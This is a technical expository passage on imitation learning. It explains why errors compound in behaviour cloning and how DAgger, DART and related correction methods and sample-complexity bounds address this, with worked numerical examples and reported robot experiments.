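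Mixing the same noise into both policies also makes them harder to tell apart. Suppose that at one step on the road, the expert never swerves and the learner swerves with probability 0.01. If each policy instead chooses at random between the two actions 10% of the time, the swerve probabilities become 0.05 and 0.059. Total variation falls only from 0.01 to 0.009, but the forward KL falls from 0.01005 to 0.00077 and the squared Hellinger distance from 0.0050 to 0.0002.

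*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* uses an example of this kind to show that noise can make the squared Hellinger distance proportional to ε² instead of ε, where ε is the error rate. If the learner swerved ten times less often, the distance would fall by a factor of ten without noise and by a factor of about 93 with it. The effect can be far larger over whole runs, where the same paper proves that, in the worst case, the distance between the clean policies can exceed the distance between the noisy ones by a factor that grows exponentially with T. With 10% noise, only about one run in 38,000 gets through 100 steps without a random choice.

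Laskey and colleagues make the reverse KL finite by adding noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations. Unlike smoothing a finished estimate, this also changes which states are recorded.

Clipping puts a ceiling on the log-ratio or the loss. If each step's log-ratio is capped at 5, the reverse KL for the learner that returns at once becomes 4.0, and with a cap of 10 it becomes 8.9. With the cap at 5, an action that the expert takes with a thousandth of the learner's probability counts the same as one the expert never takes. Liu and colleagues clip the total for each run at 1 and prove that the clipped average still controls the full reverse KL, under a condition that requires the reverse KL to be finite. That condition fails if the expert never swerves, because the divergence is then infinite from the first step on the road. Every run counts as 1, so the clipped average is the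 same whether the learner swerves once in a hundred steps or once in a billion.

Other theorems exclude infinite values by assumption. Xu, Yuan and Zhan, for example, limit the log-ratio at every step. If that limit is 5, the learner must give each action at least 0.7% of the probability the expert gives it. Liu and colleagues sometimes limit the inverse ratio for whole trajectories instead. They argue that this is more natural for a small model, because it may be unable to reproduce everything its teacher does. But a learner that ever departs from a deterministic expert cannot satisfy their limit.

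Label noise, meaning errors in the recorded actions, can make the measured divergence too low or too high. Suppose the expert never swerves, but a faulty recorder marks 1% of its steps on the road as swerves. A learner that swerves with probability 0.01 on each of those steps matches the labels perfectly, so its measured forward KL is zero, although its true forward KL over 100 steps is 1.005. A perfect copy of the expert gives the false labels probability zero, so its measured forward KL is infinite.

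Even with clean labels, a change in log loss may not reflect a change in KL if the mix of situations also changes. In a small calculation by Wang and Yang, moving a fixed policy to a different mix of situations lowers its log loss by 0.065 nats but raises its KL from the expert by 0.042 nats. The loss falls because the expert's actions are more predictable in the new mix, so their entropy is 0.107 nats lower.

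## What changes when the training data include recoveries from mistakes?

Most of the learners discussed so far could not have learned how to leave the ditch, because their experts never drove into it. If the training data also include returns to the road, a swerve need not spoil the rest of the run. How much this helps depends on how often the learner errs in the states it reaches on its own, and on how much damage a mistake does even if the expert takes over immediately.

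Ross and colleagues combine these two quantities in one bound. Let ε_own be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the learner's own states instead of the expert's. Let u be the recoverability of the task, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert is in control from the next step on. Then

cost gap ≤ u × T × ε_own.

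### Handing over to the expert

The proof uses T-step runs in which the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert acts for the rest. Let J_k be the expected cost of such a run. J_0 is the expert's cost and J_T is the learner's, so the gap between them, J_T − J_0, is the sum of the differences J_k − J_{k−1} for k from 1 to T.

In the runs that define J_t and J_{t−1}, the learner drives up to step t − 1 and the expert drives from step t + 1 onwards, so only the driver at step t differs. If the learner would choose the expert's action at that step, the difference is zero, and otherwise it is at most u. J_t − J_{t−1} is therefore at most u times the probability that the learner errs at step t of its own run. Summed over all steps, these probabilities equal Tε_own, which gives the bound.

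The table applies the bound to 100-step runs of learners that swerve with probability 0.01 at each step on the road. In the last row, no action can get the vehicle out of the ditch, and the learner chooses the same action there as the expert.

| Ditch and learner | u | Expected errors on own states (Tε_own) | Bound | Actual cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert can return at once, learner returns at once | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
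| Expert can return at once, learner stays | 1 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Nobody can leave | 99 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 36.6 |

If the expert can get out of the ditch at once, each error adds at most one step there, so the bound is almost exact. If nobody can leave the ditch, a swerve on the first step leads to 99 steps in it, even if the expert takes control after the swerve. In that case, the learner's error rate is 0.0063 on its own states, lower than the 0.01 on the expert's states, because the learner can't make further errors once it is in the ditch.

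According to Ross and colleagues, u stays bounded as the task gets longer if the expert soon gets back to where it would have been without the mistake. If the influence of past states fades by a factor of e^(−δ) per step, u is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)). In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and the bound is no better than T² times the error rate. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 in any task, but the bound is trivial because the cost gap equals Tε_own by definition.

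The linear bound and the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning are consistent because they average the error over different states. The literature sometimes confuses the two error rates. For example, Spencer and colleagues restate the T²ε bound with the error averaged over the learner's states, whereas Ross and colleagues average it over the expert's. The restated bound also holds, since u is never more than T, but its error rate can't be measured from recordings of the expert.

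### DAgger

To make ε_own small, one needs to know what the expert would do in the states the learner visits. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), obtains this information by asking the expert. It begins like behaviour cloning, by training a policy on the expert's own runs, and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
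2. Have the expert label each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
3. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.

While the learner is driving, the expert's labels do not steer the vehicle, so the learner's mistakes have their full effect. The expert can also take control at randomly chosen steps, with the fraction of these steps shrinking each round. The final policy is the one that does best in validation.

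Suppose the first policy swerves into the ditch with probability 0.01 at each step and then stays there. A single run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of reaching the ditch and contains 36.6 ditch steps on average. The expert labels each of these steps "return". If the next policy learns to return but otherwise behaves the same, the expected number of ditch steps falls from 36.6 to 0.98.

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that must choose a policy before they see the loss on which they will be judged. In round i, the loss of any policy is its error on the states that the current policy visits. A no-regret algorithm chooses policies whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least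 as fast as some parabola. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy over N rounds. At least one of the policies must do about as well as ε_N on its own states, so for that policy

cost gap ≤ uTε_N + a constant,

provided that N is of order uT, apart from logarithmic factors.

A single policy now has to match the expert both on the road and in the ditch, so ε_N can be larger than the error the same kind of policy achieves on the road alone. A learner too simple to handle both will keep making mistakes no matter how many rounds it trains for.

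Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in 2011 on two video games, with 20 rounds of training in each. In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a linear controller set the kart's steering five times per second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. The track floated in space, and the game returned the kart to the middle of the track whenever it fell off. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. With plain cloning, more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. A policy trained with SMILe, an earlier interactive method, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while the DAgger policy stopped falling after 15 rounds.

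In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations didn't show how to get over one from right against it, and cloned policies that ended up there often stayed stuck. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the expert labelled those positions, and later policies learned from the labels how to get free. DAgger's policies travelled an average of 2,980 units in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Letting the expert control Mario half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on raised this to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert freed Mario when he was stuck, so the data were more varied and had fewer repeats of the same position.

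The gain was smaller in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words letter by letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The previous guess is only a small part of the program's input in this task, and a wrong guess does not change the image of the next letter.

DAgger needs an expert who can label any state the learner happens to reach, which is easy for a planning program and harder for a person. As Spencer and colleagues point out, a human expert has to produce quick, precise commands without feeling their effect. The learner must also actually make its mistakes during training, which can be dangerous on a real robot. (For language models, a related procedure is known as on-policy distillation.)

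### When some mistakes matter more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how this can go wrong near a cliff. If the expert steers straight ahead after going over the edge, a policy that drives off at once can easily agree with the expert from then on. The last row of the table above also combines a low error rate with a high cost.

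In their alternative, AggreVaTe, the learner acts until a random step and tries some action, and the expert then finishes the run. The total cost from that step on becomes the training target, and the next policy learns to choose actions after which the expert's cost is low. The bound contains no factor u because the error is already in units of cost. However, each run supplies only one training example, whereas DAgger would get T.

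The method can also overestimate how well the learner will perform in later steps. Suppose a narrow road along a cliff is the faster route for the expert, and a longer road is safe. AggreVaTe favours the narrow road even if every policy the learner can represent would eventually fall off, because it measures the cost assuming the expert drives from then on.

### DART

In DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), Laskey and colleagues leave the expert in control but add random noise to its commands during the demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the expert has to correct it. The training data pair each state with the command the expert intended, without the noise, so the learner copies the corrections and not the disturbances.

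In the road example, suppose the software reverses 1% of the expert's actions at random. A demonstration of 100 steps then contains an average of 0.99 steps in the ditch, each labelled "return". About one in 21,000 sets of ten demonstrations would contain no such step. The expert's average cost is 0.99 per demonstration, compared with 36.6 for a DAgger run with the learner that stays in the ditch.

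To decide how much noise to add, Laskey and colleagues bound the shift term, the difference between the learner's loss on its own runs and on the demonstrations. Write P^σ for the trajectory distribution of the expert with noise of size σ. If the loss per step lies between 0 and 1, then by Pinsker's inequality

|shift| ≤ T × √( KL(P^π̂ ‖ P^σ) / 2 ).

The dynamics cancel, which leaves an average over the learner's runs:

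KL(P^π̂ ‖ P^σ) = E[ Σ ln π̂(a_t|s_t) ] − E[ Σ ln π^σ(a_t|s_t) ],

where π^σ is the noisy expert. The noise affects only the second part. To minimise the divergence, one therefore chooses the noise under which the expert would be most likely to take the learner's actions.

That calculation requires the final learner's runs, which do not exist until someone has collected the data and trained it. DART gets around this by alternating between the two:

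1. Collect demonstrations with the current noise.
2. Train a policy on all the demonstrations so far.
3. Choose the noise that makes this policy's actions most likely in the demonstrated states, preferably in demonstrations held out from training.
4. Scale the noise to match a guess at the final policy's total error, and repeat.

For a single control with bell-curve noise, step 3 minimises the average of ln σ + d²/(2σ²), where d is the difference between the learner's command and the expert's. The minimum is at σ² = the average of d². If the learner's steering is off by 1, −2, 2 and −1 degrees in four states, the average of d² is 2.5 and σ is 1.58 degrees. With several controls, d is a list of differences and the solution is a covariance matrix,

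Σ̂ = the average of d dᵀ over the demonstrated states,

which adds more noise in the directions in which the learner errs most. Step 4 multiplies Σ̂ by α/(T tr Σ̂), where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the variances and α is the guess at the total squared error over a run. If the actions are discrete, the best noise rate is simply the learner's error rate on the demonstrations.

Without step 4, DART would usually add too little noise, because it measures the learner's error in the demonstrated states. The learner that stays in the ditch errs in 1% of the states that an undisturbed expert visits, but in 37% of the states it visits itself. The noise also cannot reproduce a consistent bias. If the learner always steers one degree too far left, the formula gives noise with σ = 1 degree, which disturbs the steering to the left and right equally often. If disturbances add up uncorrected, 100 steps of this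 noise typically total about 10 degrees, while the biased learner's errors total 100 degrees.

### Does the noise make the divergence finite?

Laskey and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect DART to improve on behaviour cloning. If the expert is deterministic and the learner makes some errors, the learner sometimes does things that the expert never does, so the reverse KL is infinite. They argue that adding Gaussian noise to the expert's commands gives every command a non-zero probability under the expert, which makes the divergence finite.

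The argument works for discrete actions. If the software reverses 1% of the expert's actions, the reverse KL of the learner that stays in the ditch is 169 nats instead of infinity. But a finite divergence guarantees very little. Here it bounds the loss by 918, when the loss cannot exceed 100 anyway. A noise rate of one in a billion would also make the divergence finite, at about 768 nats, but only about one demonstration in ten million would then contain a step in the ditch, so the training data would be practically the same as for behaviour cloning.

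With continuous actions, the proof fails for a deterministic learner. The noisy expert still assigns probability zero to the learner's exact command, so the divergence from the learner to the noisy expert remains infinite.

To get a finite value, the learner needs a density too. If its commands have bell-curve noise of size σ_L around a centre that differs from the expert's by d, the divergence per step is

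KL = ln(σ/σ_L) + (σ_L² + d²)/(2σ²) − ½.

The next table compares two noise levels for the expert when d is one degree.

| Learner's noise σ_L | KL with σ = 1° | KL with σ = 2° | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 0.1° | 2.31 | 2.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.001° | 6.91 | 7.23 | 0.32 |
| Approaching 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.32 |

As the learner's noise shrinks, both divergences grow without limit, but the difference between them approaches 0.32 in favour of the smaller σ. The growth comes from the term −ln σ_L, which is part of the learner's own density and doesn't depend on the expert's noise. DART's objective omits this term and keeps the average of −ln π^σ(a_t|s_t), which is finite for any positive σ. The rule for choosing the noise therefore still works as a maximum-likelihood fit to the learner's errors, but the bound on the shift term is lost when the learner is deterministic and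 actions are continuous.

Comparing only the states partly restores the bound. The loss in each state depends on the learner's command and the expert's intended command, and the state determines both. The same proof therefore works with the distributions over sequences of states, without the noisy commands that produced them. This divergence can be finite if the robot's motors add noise of their own, but then it is also finite for behaviour cloning. Suppose the motor noise is one degree, d = 1 degree, and the next state reveals the resulting movement exactly. The divergence per step is then 0.50 without injected noise, 0.35 with injected noise of one degree, and 1.82 with ten degrees. So injected noise of about the size of the learner's error tightens the bound, but much larger noise loosens it.

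### How well DART worked

Experiments by Laskey and colleagues also suggest that the amount of noise is the critical choice. The researchers first used four simulated locomotion tasks in which a robot had to move forward without falling. The expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner was a network of the same design. To make the tasks harder, they kept only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. They compared behaviour cloning, DAgger, DART, a version of DAgger with less frequent retraining, and noise injection with a fixed amount of noise in every direction.

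DART matched DAgger on all four tasks, while behaviour cloning did worse on the two-legged Walker and on Humanoid, the task with the most controls. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. Fixed noise performed poorly and led to unsafe policies, even though it makes the KL divergence finite in the sense used in the theoretical argument.

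Laskey and colleagues also tested noise with random directions, varying only its total size. At a well-chosen size, this noise did as well as DART, but larger or smaller amounts could lead to much higher losses. So on these tasks, DART mainly helped by finding a suitable size automatically.

In the second experiment, a real Toyota robot guided by a camera had to push aside food packages in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people with experience in robotics each gave 10 demonstrations without noise, then 30 more for plain cloning and 30 for DART at each of two noise levels. The researchers tested the policies from 20 different starting arrangements. A test counted as a success if the robot could identify the bottle and had a clear path to it. A pre-planned movement then grasped the bottle.

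| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 49% |
| DART, assuming 3 times the measured squared error | 79% |
| DART, assuming 6 times the measured squared error | 72% |

The paper's abstract reports a 62% improvement, which is relative to cloning's success rate and amounts to 30 percentage points. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher noise level may have been too much for the human experts. With only four people, a 7-point difference between the noise levels is weak evidence for this, but the concern is reasonable because the theory assumes that noise doesn't change what the expert intends to do, and a person may well drive differently when noise keeps disturbing the controls. DART also teaches recoveries only from the kinds of mistake that the noise causes.

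### When plain cloning is enough

Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that noise has no advantage if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and has enough data. Spencer and colleagues call this the easy regime. In their tests with 25 demonstrations, plain cloning equalled the expert's score of 500 at balancing a pole, and on the simulated HalfCheetah robot it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. On the Walker task, cloning came close to the expert in Spencer and colleagues' tests, but Laskey and colleagues found a gap. Laskey and colleagues had cut each demonstration to 50 examples, so a shortage of data may explain the difference.

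If some error remains however much data there is, Spencer and colleagues distinguish the other two regimes by a factor C, where the learner is never more than C times as likely as the expert to be in any state. The learner's error rate on its own states is then at most C times its error rate on the expert's. Inserting this into the uTε_own bound gives

cost gap ≤ the smaller of TCuε and T²ε.

C is finite in the Goldilocks regime and infinite in the hard one. A finite C improves on T²ε only if Cu is less than T. For the expert that swerved once per thousand steps, C was about 432, so it gives no improvement in a run of 100 steps.

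Noise injection can move a task from the hard regime into the Goldilocks regime. If the expert never swerves and the learner does, C is infinite. If the software reverses 1% of the expert's actions, C falls to 63 for a learner that stays in the ditch and to about 1 for one that has learned to return. For the learner that returns, the bound is about uTε, or 1.0 over 100 steps, and the actual cost is 0.98.

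Spencer and colleagues propose a method, ALICE, that exploits a finite C without further help from the expert. It runs the learner in a simulator to estimate how often the learner visits each state, then gives more weight to recorded examples from states that the learner visits more often than the expert. If the estimated ratios of learner to expert visit frequencies are accurate, and the learner achieves a small error under the new weights, the gap is again linear in T. But reweighting cannot help in states that are missing from the recordings, such as a ditch. In the hard regime, a learner that cannot match the expert exactly needs new examples.

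### Corrections in robot training today

Robot developers now often collect these examples through human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger). A person watches the robot and takes control when it is about to fail, and the recorded correction joins the training data. This is easier than labelling every state, and the person can stop the robot before it does damage. DAgger's guarantee does not carry over directly, because it assumes labels for every state the learner visits. The intervention rate still roughly indicates how often the learner goes wrong in the states it reaches. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a clothes-folding robot, uses this rate to judge whether to collect more corrections.

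Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, changed what the operator does after taking over. The operator first moves the robot back to a situation that the demonstrations cover well, then completes the current part of the task, and the run ends there. An expert demonstrating the task would not normally move backward, because that undoes progress. But returning to a familiar position usually takes less precision than finishing from an awkward one, so the policy can learn it from less data. Returning also lets the policy try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75 and attempts are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is under 2%.

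On three real two-armed tasks, such as putting a shirt on a hanger, and one simulated task, this method outperformed the previous best with about a tenth of the data. Its performance also improved faster with additional data than it did with ordinary HG-DAgger corrections. Recoveries are rare in ordinary demonstrations. Hu and colleagues found them in 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot recordings.

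Corrections have limits even when experts are willing to supply them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, combined them with reinforcement learning on robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They observe that a human taking over disrupts the run, that the quality of corrections varies, and that corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed. They therefore used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and used rewards from the robot's own attempts to improve the rest. The full method more than doubled hourly completions on the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate, although these figures do not isolate the effect of the corrections.

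Some failures persist after corrections because the learner lacks information the expert has. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained policies on 200 demonstrations of a simulated furniture-assembly task, then added three rounds of 40 corrections each. The corrections mainly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions. In one version of the task, the scripted expert paused and realigned the parts for a number of steps set by a hidden value in its script. The policy saw only the two most recent camera frames, so it could not tell how long it had been pausing, and it sometimes repeated the alignment until time ran out. The corrections did not remove this failure because they came from the same expert and contained the same pauses. Giving the policy a longer history made such failures less of a problem.

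## Is quadratic growth a property of the problem or of the analysis?

Corrections take up an expert's time, so it matters whether long tasks need them. The T²ε theorem does not settle this, because it takes the per-step error ε as given. An engineer chooses the number of demonstrations n, and ε follows from n and the task. The engineer therefore needs to know how the performance gap between the learner and the expert grows with T when n stays fixed.

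Two results that seem to give opposite answers are compatible because they concern different amounts of learning. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee a gap below order T²/n. They let the expert follow an unrelated rule at every time step, so a longer task contains more to learn. In 2024, Foster and colleagues proved that cloning a deterministic expert with log loss has a gap of order T/n. In their linear case, the expert follows the same rule at every step.

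### A separate rule for every time step

Suppose a task has S states, and the right action in each state may depend on the time step. The learner then has to learn S × T actions, one for each state at each time step. If it copies the recorded action wherever there is one, it can err only in a state that no demonstration visited at that time step.

A state that the expert visits with probability p at some step is missing from all n demonstrations at that step with probability (1−p)ⁿ. It therefore adds at most p(1−p)ⁿ ≤ 4/(9n) to the expected error. Summing over the S states gives an ε of order S/n, so the T²ε theorem gives a cost gap of order S·T²/n.

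To show that no learner can do better in general, Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task from the states that are hardest to learn. The product p(1−p)ⁿ is largest at p = 1/(n+1), so they give each of S − 2 rare states this probability. One common state has the remaining probability, and the last state is a trap. After the expert's action, the next state is drawn again from the same distribution. Any other action leads to the trap, where the learner loses 1 unit of reward at every remaining step.

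With ten rare states, two actions and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner has a 1% chance of being in a rare state at any given step. There is a 37% chance that no demonstration contains that state at that step, in which case the learner guesses and is wrong half the time. This gives an error rate of about 0.0018 per step. The expected cost is 8.7 over 100 steps and 32.8 over 200, which is 3.8 times as much.

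DAgger, which queries the expert during training, cannot beat cloning on this task. The expert's advice inside the trap is useless, so to find out what the expert does at step 50, the learner has to get through the first 49 steps without a wrong action. The most informative thing it can do is follow the expert's advice throughout, which produces another demonstration. DAgger can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to correct. For separate rules, Foster and colleagues prove a bound for a log-loss version of DAgger in which the recoverability u replaces one factor of T.

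### Knowing the dynamics

A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the trap, because it could infer that one of the two actions leads there and that the expert never ends up there in the demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues generalise this idea in MIMIC-MD, an algorithm for deterministic experts.

MIMIC-MD splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert's actions from the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there, once it has reached a state that the first half does not cover. Because the dynamics are known, the learner can calculate the same frequencies for any candidate policy and choose the one that best matches the estimates. Maximum likelihood alone could not distinguish these candidates, because all policies that copy the demonstrations make them equally probable, whatever they do in other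 states.

The resulting gap is at most of order S·T^1.5/n. Roughly, a fraction ST/n of the expert's runs reach an uncovered state. Estimating from n demonstrations how these runs divide among S states gives an error of order √(S × (ST/n)/n) = S√T/n at each step, which adds up to S·T^1.5/n over T steps. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that even with known dynamics, no learner can guarantee a gap smaller than order S·T/n.

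### One rule for all steps

The trap task becomes easy if the expert's action in each state is the same at every step. In 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps, each rare state then appears about 100 times, so the demonstrations almost always include the expert action that the cloned policy needs.

Foster and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Π be the set of policies the learner can represent, and suppose for now that it is finite and contains the expert. If the expert is deterministic and the learner minimises log loss over n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ

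cost gap ≤ 8T × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The number of policies |Π| enters through its logarithm, which measures how much there is to learn. With A actions, S states and T steps, there are A^S deterministic policies if all steps share one rule, and A^(ST) if each step has its own. The next table gives the resulting order of the cost gap. Its last row covers tasks that succeed or fail as a whole, such as answering a question.

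| | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the number of policies | S ln A | S·T ln A |
| Gap if each step costs up to 1 | T × S ln A / n | T² × S ln A / n |
| Gap if the whole run costs up to 1 | S ln A / n | T × S ln A / n |

The T² in the right-hand column is the growth that Rajaraman and colleagues found. Most policies in use are neural networks with the same weights at every step (parameter sharing), and the left-hand column describes these better. Such a network can represent infinitely many policies, so |Π| is replaced by the number of policies left after treating nearly identical ones as the same. For simple classes with d adjustable weights, the logarithm of that number is about d, up to factors logarithmic in T.

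### The proof

Because the dynamics cancel, minimising log loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance to measure how close this policy's distribution over runs is to the expert's. They omit the factor ½, so their version, written D² here, is twice the H² defined earlier and lies between 0 and 2.

Consider a candidate policy π at distance D² from the expert π*. For one demonstration τ, the average of √(P^π(τ)/P^π*(τ)) is Σ √(P^π(τ) P^π*(τ)) = 1 − H² = 1 − D²/2. Since demonstrations are independent, the product of these square roots over n demonstrations has average (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2).

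Training can select π only if π makes the recordings at least as probable as the expert does, which requires the product to be 1 or more. A non-negative quantity reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its average. If D² is above 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, that probability is less than δ/|Π|. Even added up over all the policies in Π, the chance that training selects one so far from the expert is therefore at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

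D²(P^π̂, P^π*) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon does not appear in this bound, because a demonstration counts as one sample however long it is.

The next step converts D² into the probability ρ that the learner would disagree with the expert at least once during a run. For a run of the deterministic expert, let q be the probability that the learner would choose the expert's action at every step. Then ρ is the average of 1 − q over the expert's runs, and D² is the average of 2(1 − √q). Since 1 − q = (1 − √q)(1 + √q), which is at most 2(1 − √q), it follows that ρ ≤ D². (Foster and colleagues prove this with an extra factor of 4, which is why their theorem has an 8.)

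So far the expert has been driving, but the cost gap depends on what happens when the learner drives. Here the proof uses a symmetry. The probability of a particular run on which the two agree throughout is

p(s₁) × π*(a₁|s₁) π̂(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π*(a₂|s₂) π̂(a₂|s₂) × …

and this product is the same whichever of them is driving. The probability of at least one disagreement is therefore also the same. As before, only runs with a disagreement can add to the cost gap, by at most T each, so

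cost gap ≤ T × ρ ≤ T × D² ≤ 2T × ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

### Where the factor of T went

The older analysis guarantees a per-step error of order 1/n and multiplies it by T², while the newer one guarantees that the probability of any error in a whole run is of order 1/n and multiplies it by T. For 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the older analysis gives ε ≤ 0.0099. Its bound on a 100-step task is therefore 99, almost the maximum cost, whereas the newer analysis gives a bound of 2.0.

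Foster and colleagues point out that each step of the older argument is tight for some task. The linear bound is possible because no task with a shared rule makes both steps tight at once. Consider two learners on a 100-step task, each with ε = 0.001:

| Where the learner errs | Chance of an error in a run | Cost gap | Chance that 1,000 demonstrations contain none of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
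| At every step of one run in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 37% |
| At any step with probability 0.001, and it never recovers | 0.095 | 4.9 | About 10⁻⁴³ |

Training could easily miss the errors of the learner in the top row, but they all fall in the same few runs, and each run's cost is at most 100. The cost of the learner in the bottom row is close to half of T²ε, but 1,000 demonstrations would almost certainly reveal its errors. For training to miss errors spread out in this way, ε must be of order 1/(nT), not 1/n.

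For the learner in the bottom row, D² is 2 × (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) = 0.098. Multiplying by T gives a bound of 9.8, close to the 10 from T²ε. If the task doubles to 200 steps and ε stays at 0.001, D² rises to 0.190 and the cost nearly quadruples. The T²ε theorem is therefore correct and nearly tight for a fixed error rate. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the limit on D² stays the same, so a learner whose errors are spread out this way must have a lower ε on the longer task.

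Linear growth is the best possible without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues prove this with an example that has two states, neither of which the vehicle can ever leave. A run starts in the rarer state with probability 1/(56n), and the learner has probably never seen what the expert does there. If it guesses wrong, it incurs a loss at every step. The gap is of order T/n even if the learner can query the expert, knows the dynamics and could correct any mistake at the next step.

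Counting wrong actions gives the same improved rate as log loss if every policy in Π is deterministic and training finds one that matches all the recordings. Foster and colleagues prefer log loss partly because it tolerates imperfect training. If training falls short of the optimum by e, their bound rises by order T × e for log loss, whereas the gap can rise by T² × e for the count of wrong actions. But they sum log loss over the whole run and average the count over steps. If a policy's log loss is too high by e at every step, it is too high by T × e over the run, and the bound again rises by order T² × e.

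### Why the bound uses Hellinger distance

Finite data cannot rule out a policy with an infinite forward KL, which makes the KL hard to bound even though training with log loss minimises it. Suppose one run in 10,000 starts at an unusual junction where the expert turns left, and a candidate policy gives that turn probability zero but otherwise copies the expert. A set of 1,000 demonstrations has a 90% chance of omitting the junction, in which case the candidate fits the data as well as the expert does. Its forward KL is infinite, but its D² is only 0.0002.

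The proof avoids this problem by averaging the square root of a probability ratio, which stays finite even when the ratio is zero, while the logarithm has no lower limit. One can bound the KL divergence by assuming that every policy in Π gives each action some minimum probability. Foster and colleagues mention an analysis by Tiapkin and others that makes this assumption, but its guarantee gets worse in proportion to T even when rules are shared. Foster and colleagues expect both the need for the assumption and the dependence on T to be inherent in the KL divergence.

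The earlier bound of T times the total variation distance would give a slower rate of 1/√n, because a bound on the squared Hellinger distance D² only limits total variation to √D². With a deterministic expert, the argument through disagreements keeps the faster rate of 1/n. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) also uses the likelihood argument for imitation when the dynamics change after training.

### Experts that act at random

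The argument through disagreements fails if the expert chooses at random, because even two identical policies would often pick different actions. Foster and colleagues replace it with a bound that depends on how much the expert's own choices affect its cost. At each step, take the difference that the expert's random choice makes to the expected total cost, and square it. The sum of these squares over a run, averaged over the expert's runs, is σ². It cannot exceed the variance of the expert's total cost. Apart from constants, the bound is

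cost gap ≤ σ × √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + T ln n × ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

For a deterministic expert, σ is zero and only the second term remains. Otherwise, the first term dominates when n is large, and it shrinks only as 1/√n.

The fork from the discussion of Pinsker's inequality, where the expert takes the costly branch half the time, shows why. From 10,000 demonstrations, the learner's estimate of that probability is typically off by 0.005, which changes its expected cost over 100 steps by 0.5. This equals σ/√n, since σ is 50. Halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. If the branches were twice as long, keeping the error at 0.5 would also take four times as many, so the number of demonstrations needed is again quadratic in T, even though there is only one rule to learn.

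Random choices do less harm if their effects are brief. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the expert chooses with equal probability between an action that costs 1 and one that costs nothing, and neither has later consequences. Then σ is 5. If the learner estimates the probability from a million recorded choices, its expected total cost typically differs from the expert's by only 0.05. More generally, if no action changes the expected total cost by more than a fixed amount, σ² grows at most linearly with T, and so does the number of demonstrations needed. Foster and colleagues prove that an error of order σ/√n is unavoidable in the worst case, even for learners that can query the expert.

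This is consistent with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues, who prove a gap of order S·T² ln(n)/n for random experts, with no square root. Their gap is an average over all the datasets that the learner might receive. At the fork, some datasets make the learner take the lower-reward branch too often and others too rarely, so the average gap is zero. An engineer has only one dataset, and Foster and colleagues show that with constant probability the error of the policy learned from it is of the larger order.

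The proof by Rajaraman and colleagues rests on this averaging. They consider a policy that, in each state at each step, repeats the action from the first demonstration to reach that state at that step. Averaged over datasets, this policy has the same cost as one that copies the recorded action frequencies. If it could also follow the expert in unrecorded states, its average cost would equal the expert's. Therefore only runs that reach an unrecorded state can contribute to the gap, and these make up a fraction of order S·T ln(n)/n. Foster and colleagues suspect that the faster average rate is specific to tabular problems with few states and actions.

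### Tests on longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested whether the linear rate appears in practice by training learners with log loss on tasks whose length they could vary. Each learner had the same network design as its expert, so it could in principle represent the expert's policy. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward was 1 for every T. A flat curve in their plots therefore corresponds to a gap that grows linearly with T when up to 1 unit of reward can be lost at each step.

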